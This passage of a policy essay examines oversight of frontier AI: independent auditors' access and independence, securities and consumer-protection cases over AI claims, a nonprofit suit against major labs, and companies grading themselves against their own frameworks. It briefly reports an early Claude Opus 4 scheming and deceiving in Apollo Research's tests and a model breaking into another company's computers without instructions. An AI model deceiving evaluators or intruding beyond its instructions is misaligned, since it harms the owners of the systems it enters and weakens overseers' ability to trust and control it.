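*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release. It would be patterned on the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers fund but which can fine them or expel them from the business. Such a body could assign auditors as the researchers did in Gujarat, if the companies didn't control its appointments.

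Access is as important as payment. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about the same access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, about the idea. Chiodo thought auditors needed to question staff more than they needed documents, since a million files can be as useless as none. But he feared that auditors who worked in a company's office and joined its Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise their new friends.

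Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought this conceded too much to the company. Some redaction is unavoidable, because a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. A third party could decide what to remove, or the auditor could at least state which conclusions rest on redacted evidence, as METR did after its work at Anthropic.

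Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that the forum's check on employment misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the rules cannot prevent an evaluator from softening a report in order to be invited back. Because the developer controls access, preventing this would take more than the forum's rules. A law could do it by giving qualified evaluators a right to return.

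Closing the other loopholes would exclude some competent auditors. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, and many people with those skills have worked for a frontier developer. Banning all of them would leave few competent auditors. A waiting period of a year or two, combined with a ban on job offers during an audit, would exclude fewer of them.

### Cases about exaggerated claims

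Older laws cover what companies tell investors and customers about their use of AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. In 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, and prosecutors charged him with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

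The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000. The FTC also acted against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate, when a test found it was 53 per cent accurate.

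In all these cases, someone could check a statement about a product against the facts. A stated mission to benefit humanity is much harder to challenge in court, because US courts treat vague optimism as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on. Colossal's claim to have made dire wolves is more specific, but its truth depends on a disputed definition, so fraud would be difficult to prove.

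A developer's claim that "our model is safe" is probably too vague to create liability, but "outside experts tested this model for 200 hours before release" is either true or false. A rating of "low risk" is an opinion. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, an opinion in a company's registration statement can be misleading if the company does not believe it or leaves out facts that undermine its basis. A developer that told investors its risk was low while concealing contrary tests could therefore be liable.

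When a company goes public, investors who buy shares under a false registration statement can sue it without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic filed an amended statement in November 2026, and according to Basu, its leaked prospectus had already warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning protects the company from the charge that it hid the danger, so a company may have a legal reason to publish one whether or not it also works as marketing.

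SB 53 goes further than the older laws and is, for now, the US rule that fits safety claims most closely. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and it forbids large frontier developers to misrepresent whether they follow their own frameworks. It doesn't require proof that an investor or customer lost money. However, the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and the Attorney General would need internal records to prove bad faith.

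### The companies' warnings as evidence against them

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the defendants' own words, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

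California's Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue over business practices that break other laws. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits suing AI companies accuse them of endangering public health and interfering with other people's use of property such as computer systems. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property themselves, and they argue that they had to divert resources from other work. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

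The warnings are useful evidence because a company cannot easily dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist. They show that the defendants knew of the danger, but not that any particular model is unlawful. Some also long predate the products at issue. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably end the world. The July break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence because it is a documented intrusion into someone else's computers.

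A judge who accepted that evidence could order something much narrower than the plaintiffs want, such as stricter isolation during tests. Stopping five companies from developing any new model would be an extraordinary step for a state court and would leave their foreign rivals free to continue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the day after the filing that no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

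The suit could also make companies less candid. If plaintiffs use every warning as evidence, lawyers will advise executives to stop giving warnings, and the public will learn less about the risks. Compulsory disclosure reduces this danger because companies must report their tests even if their lawyers would prefer not to.

### Expertise without power

The IUCN's canid specialists corrected Colossal's claim about the dire wolf within two weeks, but could not stop the company from making more of the animals. Findings from Britain's AI Security Institute similarly cast doubt on Anthropic's reassuring test results for Claude Mythos 5.2, but the institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot block a release.

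Advice can sometimes stop a model's release, though. In 2025 Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further, released a later version and published Apollo's advice. Apollo had no legal power, but it had access before release and a developer willing to listen. The canid specialists had neither, since Colossal's first three wolves were already alive when the public heard about them.

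The lesson therefore applies only partly to AI. Experts without power can change a product if they see it early and the company cooperates. They help least when the company refuses, so the European Commission's power to restrict a model matters even if it seldom uses it.

### Companies that grade themselves

Colossal published an assessment of its own project against the IUCN's principles. AI developers also assess themselves, but usually against frameworks they wrote. SB 53 legally requires developers to follow their frameworks but doesn't dictate the content, so it is harder to show that a company has violated a vague framework than a precise one.

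When a company both writes and interprets a rule, ambiguity tends to work in its favour, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that this one could not, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

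The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published a framework and the law had made it enforceable. Self-assessment can be strict, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September under a standard that nobody else could have enforced. But outsiders cannot tell a strict assessment from a lenient one unless they see the standard and the results. SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes and explains any material change within 30 days. Readers can then compare the two versions, which they cannot do with the unpublished limits in Colossal's document.

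### Governments as promoters and customers

Doug Burgum praised Colossal while he ran the agency that might have to regulate it, and that agency later became the company's partner in a biobank. The Trump administration has a similar relationship with AI developers on a much larger scale. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the accord's launch, praised it for favoring work with AI companies over regulating them. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews, on the grounds that the order burdened innovation. The National Security Agency, which is central to the voluntary reviews, also has an obvious use for models that are good at hacking.

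A government that buys from a company can be a demanding customer, but in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its power as a customer to press for fewer restrictions. It banned Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

California is better evidence against the lesson. The state depends on the AI industry for jobs and taxes, yet it passed SB 53 and is investigating OpenAI. *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News) reports that Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill for AI "speed limits". The state's economic interest still had some effect, since Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 and the legislature weakened SB 53. But Bonta is elected separately from Newsom, so he was free to investigate a company that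 Newsom wanted to keep in the state. Colossal faced no comparable official, because the federal agencies with power over its wolves all answer to the same president.

### Whether the rules came too early

One objection to all these rules is that they favour large companies. A $5 million audit would cost a company earning $500 million 1 per cent of its revenue, but a company earning $50 billion only 0.01 per cent. SB 53 largely avoids this by exempting smaller companies from its heavier duties. The EU's threshold depends on computing power, so a small company with a very large model would have to comply. The risk with the accord is instead that six of the richest companies in the industry could end up writing the rules for their future competitors, because its signatories agreed to develop safety standards together and accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law.

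Others object that the evidence is too weak to justify rules. Newsom made this argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and yearly outside audits. He said the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. At that time, a model breaking into another company's computers without instructions was a speculative harm, but it happened less than two years later.

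The incident doesn't prove that Newsom's veto was wrong, since nobody knows whether an auditor would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment. The sceptics can also draw some support from SB 53, whose drafters had to guess what a serious incident would look like and set the threshold too high to cover the first one. But this is a better argument for collecting evidence early than for waiting. Airlines and pilots report near misses as well as crashes, and safety agencies use the reports to find faults before anyone dies. A duty to report every unauthorised intrusion by a model, harmful or not, would take a developer little effort and would give lawmakers the evidence that Newsom found missing.
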